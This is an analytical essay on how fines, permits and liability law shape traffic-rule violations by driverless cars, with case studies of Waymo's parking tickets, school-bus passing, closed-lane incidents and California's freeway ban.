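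Studies haven't shown that heavier penalties reliably deter companies, though they should if companies really behaved like this. *How to Punish a Corporation* describes Simpson and colleagues' review of 116 studies, which found that punitive sanctions did not consistently deter corporate crime. The effects were even weaker in newer, better-designed studies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined 58 studies and found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and even that didn't work consistently, whereas combinations of measures did. These studies cover corporate crime in general, and many corporate crimes are harder to detect than a car crossing a line, so fines might work better on robotaxi operators.

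One reason for the weak effects may be that a company isn't a single decision-maker. The legal department may pay the fines while another team gets the credit for shorter trips. Lawyers may forbid any deliberate violation, however profitable, because a written policy of breaking the law would look terrible in court. Engineers may want to stop their cars from getting stuck. Ludwick told Bindley that Waymo's cars now cross double yellow lines because the traffic rules conflict. He didn't cite a small expected fine as a reason.

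Reputation matters too. In November 2026, ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* reported that Waymo had stopped its freeway rides after the state's ban. The ban applied only in California, but Waymo withdrew from freeways across the United States, according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. Fines can't explain the nationwide withdrawal, but concern about other states' permits or customers' trust could. We can add both concerns to the model, but then almost any cautious decision looks rational.

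A company probably fits the model better than a driver does for small, frequent consequences, such as fines and delays, because it can measure them. It has to guess about rare, severe ones, such as losing a permit, much as a driver guesses the chance of a crash.

### Whose interests should the car count?

The operator's calculation leaves out harm to others unless the operator has to pay for it. Passengers may want to go faster than the operator or people on the street would like. One proposal is to let the passenger decide how much weight each side gets.

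Contissa and colleagues call their version the "Ethical Knob". They designed it for unavoidable crashes, not for ordinary violations. The simplest form has three settings: altruistic puts other people first, impartial counts everyone equally, and egoistic puts the passengers first. A continuous version gives the passenger's life a weight x between 0 and 1 and the other person's life a weight of 1 − x.

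Suppose x is 0.6, so the passenger's life has a weight of 0.6 and the pedestrian's has a weight of 0.4, making the passenger's count 1.5 times as much. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted harm is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the risk to the pedestrian were 70%, the weighted harm of going straight would be 0.28, and the car would go straight. An impartial car would still swerve, because a 50% chance of a death is lower than a 70% chance.

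At x = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. A manufacturer whose knob permitted an illegal choice would be liable along with the passenger.

Their main argument for the knob is that it returns the decision to someone whose life is at stake. The law may excuse people who harm others to save themselves, but it is less likely to excuse a programmer who makes that choice for them. They also think people may refuse to buy cars with a compulsory impartial setting. In 2015 surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, most people approved of cars that minimise total deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

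We could use the same weights for speeding. Leaving out the fine, the faster speed on the Washington trip is worth 43 cents to the people in the car and costs others 67 cents. An impartial car would keep to 70 mph, but one with a fairly mild preference for its passengers (x above about 0.61) would speed.

The argument for letting passengers choose is much weaker here, though. A passenger who wants to arrive five minutes earlier is not in danger, so they can't claim to be saving their own life, except perhaps on the way to hospital. The knob also resembles the dial in the experiment by Köbis and colleagues, which let people ask for more profit without explicitly asking for cheating. A passenger who would refuse to approve a particular violation might happily turn a knob towards "faster".

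Even an impartial car needs a way to combine several people's interests. Contissa and colleagues describe a car that can either go straight, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Going straight causes fewer expected deaths, 0.9 against 1.8. But a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which protects whoever is worst off, favours swerving because nobody then faces more than a 60% risk. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they were would face a 22.5% chance of dying if the car went straight and a 45% chance if it swerved.

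The Rawlsian rule would be stricter about traffic violations because it protects the worst-off person. Adding up gains and losses instead allows many small time savings to outweigh a serious risk to one pedestrian.

A robotaxi operator has its own reason not to offer passengers such a knob. A selfish setting would save a passenger a minute or two on a ten-minute ride, but any violation it caused would put the whole fleet's permit at risk.

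## Who is fined or held liable when there is no driver?

San Bruno police saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and stopped it, but they had no driver to cite. California's traffic law applied only to human "drivers", as the car-news site AutoSpies explains, so police could ticket a driverless car for parking violations but not for moving violations.

Parking tickets can be issued without identifying a driver because they go to the car's owner, no matter who parked it. Some American states do the same with speed-camera tickets. Texas went further in 2017 and made the owner of the automated driving system the car's operator for the purposes of traffic law.

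California also had a legal substitute for the driver, but not a useful one. *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), AGORA's copy of the state's 2024 law on driverless cars, defines the "operator" of a car with an empty driver's seat as whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". That could mean the passenger who taps the start button, an employee who sends the car out, or the company. The definition also applies only to the part of the Vehicle Code on autonomous vehicles. Fining the passenger would be pointless, since the passenger didn't choose the U-turn and can't prevent the next one.

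### California's notice has no fine attached

Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the detailed rules in its *Order to Adopt*. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for a priority review because the car's driving looked dangerous.

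The notice goes to the "manufacturer", which in California includes a company that adds automated driving to a car built by another company. For a Waymo car, the notice goes to Waymo, not the carmaker.

Neither the law nor the DMV's rules attach a fine to the notice, although California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes it as letting police "cite AV companies for moving violations". Under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute that the violation happened. Because the fine is zero, the expected fine in the decision model is zero however many violations the police see.

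The trucking magazine Land Line reported early complaints from critics that AB 1777 didn't specify what would happen to a company that received a notice, or to one that failed to pass it on. The DMV had to work out the details, including any penalties.

The rules the DMV adopted address the critics' concerns only indirectly. After a notice, the DMV can demand the car's sensor data and video, an explanation of what went wrong and a list of every incident of the same type. A notice about one illegal U-turn can therefore oblige the company to disclose every illegal U-turn its fleet has made, which goes further than a human driver's ticket. If the company doesn't respond in time, or breaks any other rule on deployment, such as the duty to forward notices, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. The DMV can also start the same inquiry from a credible public report, including one posted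 online, even if no police officer was there.

This probably works better for dangerous violations than for minor ones. A driver in Queensland knows they can lose their licence at 12 points. An operator in California has no such threshold and may reasonably assume that the DMV won't restrict its permit over a few harmless rolling stops. The rules require companies to report their mileage every quarter, so the DMV could publish a rate of notices per million miles above which it would act. Unlike ordinary licence points, such a rate wouldn't penalise a fleet just for being large.

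Deliberate violations are riskier for the company than mistakes. To get a permit, the company must certify that it designed its system to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the people in the car or other road users. A policy of rolling through stop signs to save time would contradict that certification, and false or misleading information in an application is a ground for suspension. If a car rolls through because its software misread the junction, that doesn't show that the company lied.

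### Fines for blocking emergency crews

California has since created a financial penalty, but only for a narrow range of behaviour. Driverless cars had been getting in the way of fire engines and ambulances, and a San Francisco supervisor called for fines in July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The governor signed a state law on the subject on September 30.

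Under *SB 1246* (GovBuddy, 2026), a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per car if a commercial driverless car is still obstructing an emergency operation more than 30 minutes after an official asks the company to send a technician. It can also impose up to $5,000 each time the company fails to send a technician promptly or, in a fleet-wide breakdown, fails to warn the local authorities. A violation is not a crime. The court must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was a repeat, and may consider circumstances outside the company's control. The law takes effect in July 2028.

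The larger penalty is for leaving a car in the way rather than for letting it get there. A car can block a fire engine for 25 minutes after the request without triggering that penalty, although 25 minutes is a long time in a house fire. The operator therefore has a strong reason to station technicians nearby but a weaker one to keep its cars out of the scene.

Only a city attorney or county counsel can sue, and the city or county that sues keeps the money. Tsebelis's result, that higher fines don't reduce violations, holds only if the enforcer can't keep the money. A city that can collect $10,000 has a reason to keep enforcing the law even when violations become rare, so in this case a higher penalty should reduce violations.

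### Restricting the permit

For anything more serious, California's remedy is to restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit. The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if the cars pose an "imminent hazard". It can also immediately suspend cars that have an open federal safety recall of their driving system. A company can ask for a hearing, which must be held within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts the restriction once the company satisfies it that the problem is fixed.

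A restriction can limit the number of cars, the area they serve, their hours, or the roads and weather they drive in, or it can require a human on board. On November 17, 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that the DMV had declared the cars an imminent hazard on freeways after recent incidents. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the cars had driven through construction zones. The ban covered only freeways, so Waymo could keep carrying passengers on city streets.

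A regulator can make more credible threats if it can partially restrict a permit as well as revoke it. Operators know that a regulator will hesitate to shut down a whole service over a minor fault. In the earlier example of a fleet that commits a million violations, a 0.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing a £100 million permit cost £100,000 on average. A 2% chance of a restriction that costs £5 million has the same average cost and is a much more believable threat.

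A permit suspension can still put a company out of business. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had at first shown them only the part of the video before the car pulled over. Cruise disputed this.

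Cruise stopped its driverless rides nationwide within days, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending over $10 billion on it. Cruise's state and federal fines came to about $2.1 million, so losing its permit and the public's trust hurt it far more than the fines did. We can't tell how much of the damage came from the crash and how much from the dispute over the video, but an operator that plans to break rules quietly should worry about ending up in a similar dispute.

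### Britain moves the duty to the company

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the missing driver more systematically. Some automated cars will carry a "user-in-charge", a person seated where they can take over the driving. This person can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, such as when it speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for other duties, such as insurance and seat belts, and for their own driving after taking over. For cars without such a person, including robotaxis, the Act requires a licensed operator.

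The company that put the car forward for authorisation, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must keep it driving safely and lawfully. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the Act treats it as a "traffic infraction". Regulators can investigate, order the company to fix the problem, impose a financial penalty, or suspend the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator, or falsifying it, is a crime. Cruise's dispute with the DMV shows why this offence could matter more than any single infraction.

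Unlike California's notice, the British system can impose a financial penalty for ordinary bad driving even when there is no driver. But most of the system is not yet in force. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Whether the penalties affect an operator's choices at the blocked lane will depend on how large they are in practice and whether regulators use them for minor infractions.

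### Germany asks a human first

German law involves a person in the decision when a driverless car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The car must first put itself into a safe state, normally by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the technical supervision, the person it can alert when it needs approval, and sends the data needed to judge the manoeuvre.

At the blocked lane, the car would stop behind the truck and propose crossing the solid line. The supervisor would look at the camera images and approve or refuse. Even if the supervisor approves, the car must still check the manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

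Having a remote supervisor approve violations removes part of the difficulty that Sartor and colleagues raise, because engineers no longer have to settle every violation when they build the car. Somebody who can see the street decides, and investigators can ask that person why. But like the engineer, the supervisor isn't in the car and takes no physical risk. If the supervisor also works for the operator and has a queue of waiting cars to clear, the pressure to approve may be strong. The procedure is also too slow when a child runs into the road, so it is better suited to violations that save time than to those that prevent a crash.

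### Who pays for a crash?

Fines go to the state, so they don't compensate people injured by a car. After a crash between human drivers, an injured person usually sues for negligence, which requires showing that the other driver failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury.

American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand in 1947. A person is negligent if

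B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the chance of an accident without it and L is the loss if the accident happens. This looks much like the driver's own calculation, but with one important difference: L includes everyone's losses.

Suppose a passenger values time at $20 an hour, so waiting three minutes behind the truck costs $1. If passing the truck carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a crash that costs $2 million in total, the expected loss is $20, so passing is negligent. If the road is straight and empty and the chance is only 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is 20 cents, and the car doesn't have to wait under the formula. Saving time is a legitimate reason to pass under the formula, as long as the danger to other people counts in full.

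A passenger in a driverless car isn't driving, so cannot be negligent in driving it. The injured person can instead claim that the operator was negligent, for example in how it tested or maintained its cars, or sue the manufacturer under product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect. The defect can be in manufacturing, such as a badly fitted sensor in one car, or in design, such as a planner that makes every car cut in too closely. Design defects are the kind that matters for traffic violations, because the decision to break a rule is part of the design.

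In many American states, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. Such an alternative often exists for software, since the company may fix the fault within weeks of the crash. But proving it can take expert witnesses and months of argument about code, which may be worthwhile after a death but is hardly worthwhile for an injury like a broken wrist.

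The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have therefore proposed a simpler test, which would hold the computer driver to the standard of a careful human driver and make the manufacturer liable when it falls short. The victim would then have to show only that a careful human would have braked. A 2018 case from San Francisco nearly tested this approach. A motorcyclist sued General Motors after a collision with a Cruise car, claiming that the car itself had driven negligently. General Motors accepted that the car had to use reasonable care but denied that it had failed to do so. The two sides settled, so no court decided the point.

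The human standard raises a difficulty for cars that are safer than people on average, because even a fleet with half the crash rate of human drivers will cause some crashes that any attentive person would have avoided. Under negligence law, the fleet's better average doesn't excuse those crashes, just as a surgeon's excellent record doesn't excuse one careless operation. The standard can also be too lenient, since a car with laser sensors shouldn't escape liability because a human couldn't have seen the cyclist in the dark.

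Some countries spare the victim most of this argument. In Great Britain, under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In Germany, the keeper of a driverless car is liable for deaths and injuries it causes, up to €10 million, even if the keeper is not at fault. California leaves fault to the courts but requires the manufacturer to have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, so that there is money to pay a judgment.

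### Does breaking a traffic rule prove fault?

Breaking a rule makes a human driver much easier to sue. In many American states, a driver who violates a safety law without an excuse is automatically negligent if the law was meant to prevent that type of accident. Under this doctrine, called negligence per se, the court doesn't apply the Hand formula. A driver who crosses a double yellow line and hits an oncoming car can't argue that crossing was sensible on balance, because the legislature has already decided that it wasn't.

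The most relevant excuse for breaking a traffic rule is that obeying it would have been more dangerous. Swerving across the line to avoid a child would normally qualify, but doing so to save three minutes would not.

California's version, set out in its Evidence Code, is a presumption that defendants can rebut by showing that they did what a prudent person "who desired to comply with the law" would have done. A driver who missed a stop sign hidden by a tree might be able to show this. A company that instructed its cars to roll through stop signs could not, because it never wanted to comply. So a deliberate violation is worse for the company than an accidental one in court as well as before the regulator.

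It is less clear how these doctrines apply to software. If a traffic rule applies only to a "driver", the company can argue that nobody violated it, the same gap that protected the Waymo in San Bruno. Courts would probably reject this argument in a serious injury case, since they could treat the car's driving as the company's conduct. But AB 1777 doesn't settle the matter, because a police notice isn't proof of a violation.

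A driverless car can provide far better evidence after a crash than a human driver, who can insist that the light was still amber. The California DMV requires driverless cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and manufacturers to keep that data for three years. If the car also logged its legal reasoning, as Sartor and colleagues suggest, the log might show that the car had identified the rule and broken it anyway.

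The largest recent verdict involved a car with a driver. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ruled on a 2019 crash in Florida, where a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that needs constant human supervision, ran through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light and killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on him, a share that no driver could have taken if the car had been driverless. It put the other third on Tesla and ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

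### When the company has done the sums

A company that has calculated whether a violation is worthwhile is at particular risk of punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over a rear-end crash in which a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. The jurors had heard that Ford knew about the danger and had put off inexpensive improvements. The judge reduced the amount to $3.5 million.

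The economist Kip Viscusi tested this reaction in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave several hundred people who were eligible for jury service a description of a car company whose design had led to deaths. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save and had decided against the change. Participants were no more lenient toward these companies than toward those that had made no such comparison, and tended to award more against them. Companies that had put a higher value on each life, and so had taken safety more seriously, faced even larger awards, perhaps because the larger figure gave participants a higher starting point.

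Mock jurors read a short summary and don't hear a defence lawyer or argue with each other, so real awards may differ. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who wants driverless cars to weigh harms and benefits openly. A responsible engineer should write down, for example, that crossing the line saves 40,000 hours a year and causes one extra serious injury, but that memo is also what a victim's lawyer would most like to find. The company may decide not to write it and may prefer a network trained on human driving, which breaks the same rules without leaving a written record of the trade-off.

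The economic case for punitive damages is weaker for driverless cars than for most industries. Polinsky and Shavell argue that punitive damages make sense when a wrongdoer often escapes liability. If victims succeed in only one case in four, damages should be four times the harm, so that the wrongdoer pays for the full harm on average. A company whose driverless cars record their own crashes should rarely escape liability. Jurors, however, usually react to the idea of trading lives for money, and better detection doesn't change that reaction.

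The risk also depends on the country. German courts don't award punitive damages and English courts rarely do, so an operator in Munich faces less risk from a written analysis than one in Los Angeles.

### Liability without fault

Shavell thinks fault-based liability will lose its purpose once all cars are driverless. Negligence law gives drivers a reason to look, brake and signal properly, because those who do so owe no damages. Passengers in a driverless car can't do any of these things, so a court has no reason to ask whether they took enough care.

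The number of crashes still depends on how safe companies make the cars and how far people travel in them. Negligence law handles distance badly, because courts don't consider whether a trip was worth making. A company whose cars meet the legal standard pays nothing for the crashes that still happen, so the price of a ride doesn't include their cost, and people travel more than they would if it did.

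The alternative is strict liability, under which someone pays for the harm whether or not they were at fault. Under ordinary strict liability, each of Shavell's two travellers bears only $25,000 of a $50,000 crash. He would therefore have each pay $25,000 in damages to the state instead of to the other.

Suppose a safety feature costs $400 and lowers a car's lifetime chance of such a crash by one percentage point. It reduces the expected losses of the buyer and the other traveller by $250 each, so it is worth $500 in total. Under ordinary liability, the buyer saves only $250 and turns it down. If the buyer also owed $25,000 to the state after a crash, as Shavell proposes, the feature would save them the full $500 and they would buy it. Liability also affects how much people drive. A trip with a 1-in-50,000 chance of a crash creates an expected loss of 50 cents for each traveller, or a dollar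 in total. Someone who gains 80 cents from the trip will make it under ordinary liability but stay at home under Shavell's rule.

Under this system, the payment is the same whether or not the car broke a traffic rule. On the 50-mile motorway trip in Washington State, driving at 80 mph instead of 70 gained the driver 14 cents but cost everyone together 24 cents. If whoever chose the speed had to pay the full crash loss, they would face that 24-cent loss and keep to 70 even without a speeding fine. For a passenger who values time at over $33 an hour, the faster trip would be worthwhile even after counting everyone's losses. Keeping the 29-cent expected fine as well would stop passengers who value their time at between about $33 and $36 an hour from speeding, even though by this reckoning their faster trip would be worthwhile. People who think a speed limit is there to be obeyed, and not just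 to put a price on danger, will see this as a reason to keep the fine.

Under Shavell's proposal, damages go to the state, so victims would have to rely on their own insurance. That is tolerable for two insured travellers, but a child hit on the pavement may have no insurance and would get nothing from the company whose car hit them. The reason for paying the state is also weaker when the victim is a pedestrian, because ordinary compensation already makes the company pay for nearly all the harm.

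Another objection is that the system gives nobody a reason to report a crash. An injured person normally sues because they will receive the money. If the money goes to the state instead, both travellers are better off keeping quiet about a minor collision. Regulators would have to find out about crashes some other way, though this is easier with driverless cars than with human drivers. California already requires companies to submit crash reports.

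### While humans still share the road

Shavell's argument assumes that no human drives, which won't be true for a long time. The model by Di, Chen and Talley covers the period until then, when human drivers share the road with driverless cars. In the model, a lawmaker first chooses how to divide the losses from a crash. The manufacturer and the human drivers then choose how much care to take, knowing the rule.

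Their simulations show that human drivers may become less careful as the cars around them get safer, which economists call moral hazard. How much less careful they become depends on the liability rule. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a crash between a human driver and a driverless car costs $100,000. The chance of a crash on a given trip is 3 in 100,000 if the human is careless and 1 in 100,000 if careful. Being careful takes $1 worth of the human's time and effort and lowers the expected loss by $2, so it is worth doing.

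But the human will do it only if they bear more than half of the loss. If the manufacturer always pays, the human saves the dollar, and the expected loss rises from $1 to $3 a trip. The manufacturer could respond by making its cars more cautious, but that would slow its passengers and perhaps encourage human drivers to be even more careless. A rule that made careless humans pay would avoid this. Assigning fault is therefore still useful as long as one of the two vehicles has a driver.

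Drivers probably respond less to the law than they do in the model. Finnish drivers didn't slow down to avoid a jump of several hundred euros in their speeding fines, apparently because they didn't know at what speed it applied, and few people know how a court would divide the loss from a crash. Drivers also want to avoid injury, whoever pays for the damage. Moral hazard should be stronger where the human driver is unlikely to be hurt, as when one pushes in front of a robotaxi at walking pace and relies on it to brake.

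Such a driver is taking a bigger legal risk than they may realise. Fault is hard to establish when it comes down to one driver's word against the other's, as it often does, but a driverless car's cameras record the human driver too.

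## Which rules do driverless cars break today?

The best-documented violations by driverless cars are parking offences, since parking tickets don't require a driver. Moving violations are harder to count, because California police couldn't cite driverless cars for them until July 2026. The evidence comes mostly from recalls, videos and complaints, and most of it concerns Waymo, the largest American operator. A smaller company could break rules more often per mile and attract less notice.

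Some of these violations are errors. Others are design choices that somebody approved in advance, or practices that an operator could stop but tolerates. Each of these three kinds needs different evidence.

| Type of violation | Evidence for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error of perception or planning | Logs or a recall report trace it to a misread scene or a badly chosen manoeuvre | Entering closed freeway lanes |
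| Deliberate design choice | A setting, specification or company statement permits it | Tesla's "rolling stop" |
| Tolerated practice | The operator knows it keeps happening, has the means to stop it and carries on | Stopping at the same ticketed kerb in San Francisco |

A violation can change type over time. A car that misreads a sign makes an error, but if the company learns of the fault and keeps sending cars past the sign, it is tolerating the violation.

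### Are parking fines just a price?

According to city records made public in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), Waymo's cars received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and 4,131 more by mid-July 2026. The fines for both periods came to $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. In all of 2024, the cars received 589 tickets.

If Waymo treats the fine as a price, it should stop illegally wherever a legal stop would cost it more than the expected fine, and obey the rule elsewhere. Calculating the fine per ride requires the number of rides, and there is no public count for San Francisco alone. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo was providing more than 1 million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County combined in late 2025. At that rate, it would have provided about 18.5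 million over the period. The table shows how the fine per ride depends on San Francisco's share of those rides.

| San Francisco's share of those trips | Trips | Trips per ticket | Fine per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.5 million | 2,200 | 5 cents |
| Half | 9.3 million | 1,100 | 10 cents |
| A quarter | 4.6 million | 560 | 21 cents |

These figures are rough because the number of rides was growing throughout. But the fine per trip can't be much lower than the top row, since dividing the 2025 fines by all 14 million trips Waymo made that year, in every city, still gives 3.4 cents. On a $15 fare, 21 cents would be only 1.4%.

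The average fine per trip understates the expected fine for an illegal stop, because it also counts trips that used a legal kerb. If San Francisco had half of Waymo's trips and one in ten involved an illegal stop, the expected fine was about $1 per illegal stop. That is more than the passenger gains if stopping illegally saves two minutes, worth 67 cents at $20 an hour. If one trip in five involved an illegal stop, the expected fine was about 50 cents, and the time saved was worth more than the fine. Waymo can check the actual share of trips with illegal stops in its own data, but outsiders can't.

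The fines haven't kept tickets per car down. In 2024, Waymo received about two tickets for each of its roughly 300 cars in the city. *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post very hostile to the company, puts the rate at 5.2 tickets per car in 2025 and 6.3 a year in 2026, based on the Bay Area fleet. Ottenheimer calculates that the 2026 fines come to $1.96 per car per day, less than the price of parking in a garage near Fisherman's Wharf.

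San Francisco issued about 1.2 million tickets in 2024, according to Heise's *Waymo*, and has nearly 500,000 registered vehicles, according to Herger. That is about 2.4 tickets per vehicle, although visitors received some of them. Waymo's cars now get well over twice as many each. But a robotaxi may stop dozens of times a day, while many private cars park only once or twice, so Waymo probably gets fewer tickets per stop.

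The most common type of violation has also changed. In 2024, it was parking during street cleaning, with 138 tickets, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Slapped With 589 Parking Tickets In San Francisco Last Year*. Since then, it has been stopping in stands (spaces reserved for buses and other specific vehicles), with 2,038 tickets. A company can easily avoid street-cleaning tickets because the city posts the times in advance. Avoiding stands is harder because it can mean giving up a convenient place to pick up passengers. Waymo may have fixed the easier problems first, though the growth of its passenger service could also explain the change.

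Three places account for 15% of the tickets. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) lists 577 at 85 North Point Street near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at 150 Beach Street and 288 on Drumm Street. At the average fine, the North Point tickets alone would have cost about $66,000, roughly as much as all of Waymo's San Francisco parking fines for 2024. Waymo has received more than one ticket a day at that address, so it must know about the problem, and it could block the address in its software.

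Waymo told reporters that it pays the tickets "like any other driver", that it is working with the city's fleet programme and that its software keeps learning. Herger thinks the city shares the blame. He argues that the cars are mostly stopping for passengers, and that free kerb space is so scarce that a legal stop would often be too far from where the passenger wants to be. That may be a good argument for more loading zones, but it also implies that Waymo's cars stop illegally because the legal option is too inconvenient.

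In Austin, Waymo received 83 parking tickets worth $9,325 between 2024 and July 2026, and 64 of them were for stopping in tow-away zones, according to CarScoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. (The categories it lists add up to 86, so some tickets may cover more than one violation.) The largest fine was $519, for using a space reserved for disabled drivers. Dnistran reports in *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* that the Austin fleet has grown to about 200 cars. Even if it averaged half that size, each car received about 0.4 tickets a year, compared with more than five in San Francisco.

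The average fine was almost the same in both cities, at $112 and $115, so the size of the fine can't explain the difference. Austin may have more kerb space or fewer parking officers. Either would fit the decision model, since stopping legally is easier where there is plenty of space, and the expected fine is lower where officers are rare. But these ticket counts don't show which matters more.

Delivery companies faced this problem long before robotaxis did. Under the Stipulated Fine Program, run by New York City's Department of Finance, companies with commercial fleets give up the right to contest their parking tickets and pay a reduced, set amount for each type of violation. A private driver who double-parks can contest the ticket but otherwise owes the full fine. The programme saves the city many hearings, but it also turns the fine into something like a fee and lowers it for the companies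 that double-park most.

San Francisco doesn't appear to give Waymo a discount like this, since the average fine rose from $110 in 2024 to $115. In Austin, Waymo says it may contest tickets it thinks the city issued by mistake, and Dnistran reports that two cases were dismissed through a plea bargain.

Koopman told reporters that the money for a ticket "is nothing to Waymo". The record mostly supports him. Waymo pays its fines but keeps getting tickets, and these cluster where stopping is most useful. At the best-known kerbs, at least, Waymo tolerates illegal stops. This doesn't show that anyone there has compared the fines with the value of the stops, because the company could behave the same way if parking were simply a low priority for its engineers.

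### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began slowing down or stopping for these buses and then driving on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

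Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. New software then changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past to get out of the way.

This was an error, but it involved a feature Waymo had chosen. Keeping clear of buses is normally sensible, but the engineers had not made sure that the duty to stop would always take priority. Waymo found the cause in October and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17 to correct the order of priority. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

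Austin's school district counted 19 such violations, five of them after the promised fix, Wessling reported for The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children were getting on and off buses. NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had done so (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request without explaining why, according to CBT News.

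From that point, the violations are harder to call mere errors, because Waymo knew about them and could have kept its cars off the road for a few hours each school day. But it had just updated the software and may have believed the problem was solved. It also says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, who might have replaced them during those hours. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often humans pass school buses illegally, so the company seems to have compared its cars with human drivers as well as with the law.

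In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update therefore didn't end the problem, but the weekly rate of incidents could still have fallen a lot. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the update was much longer and the fleet was growing.

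Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation.

### Closed lanes and a police roadblock

The freeway violations look more like plain errors, because driving into a construction site benefits nobody. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the violations to software that had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

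Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on June 25, but eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, Rivers reports. Waymo then changed the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had marked off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries.

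On November 6, the California Highway Patrol was running a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. Maxwell describes a video in which a Waymo comes dangerously close to a patrol car and then apparently tries to get past, at one point with its turn signal on. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder, according to Rivers. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

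The turn signal suggests that the overtaking was planned. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic. An impatient human might have knowingly overtaken the police, and that would look the same on video. Only the car's logs could show whether its software had identified the patrol cars as police.

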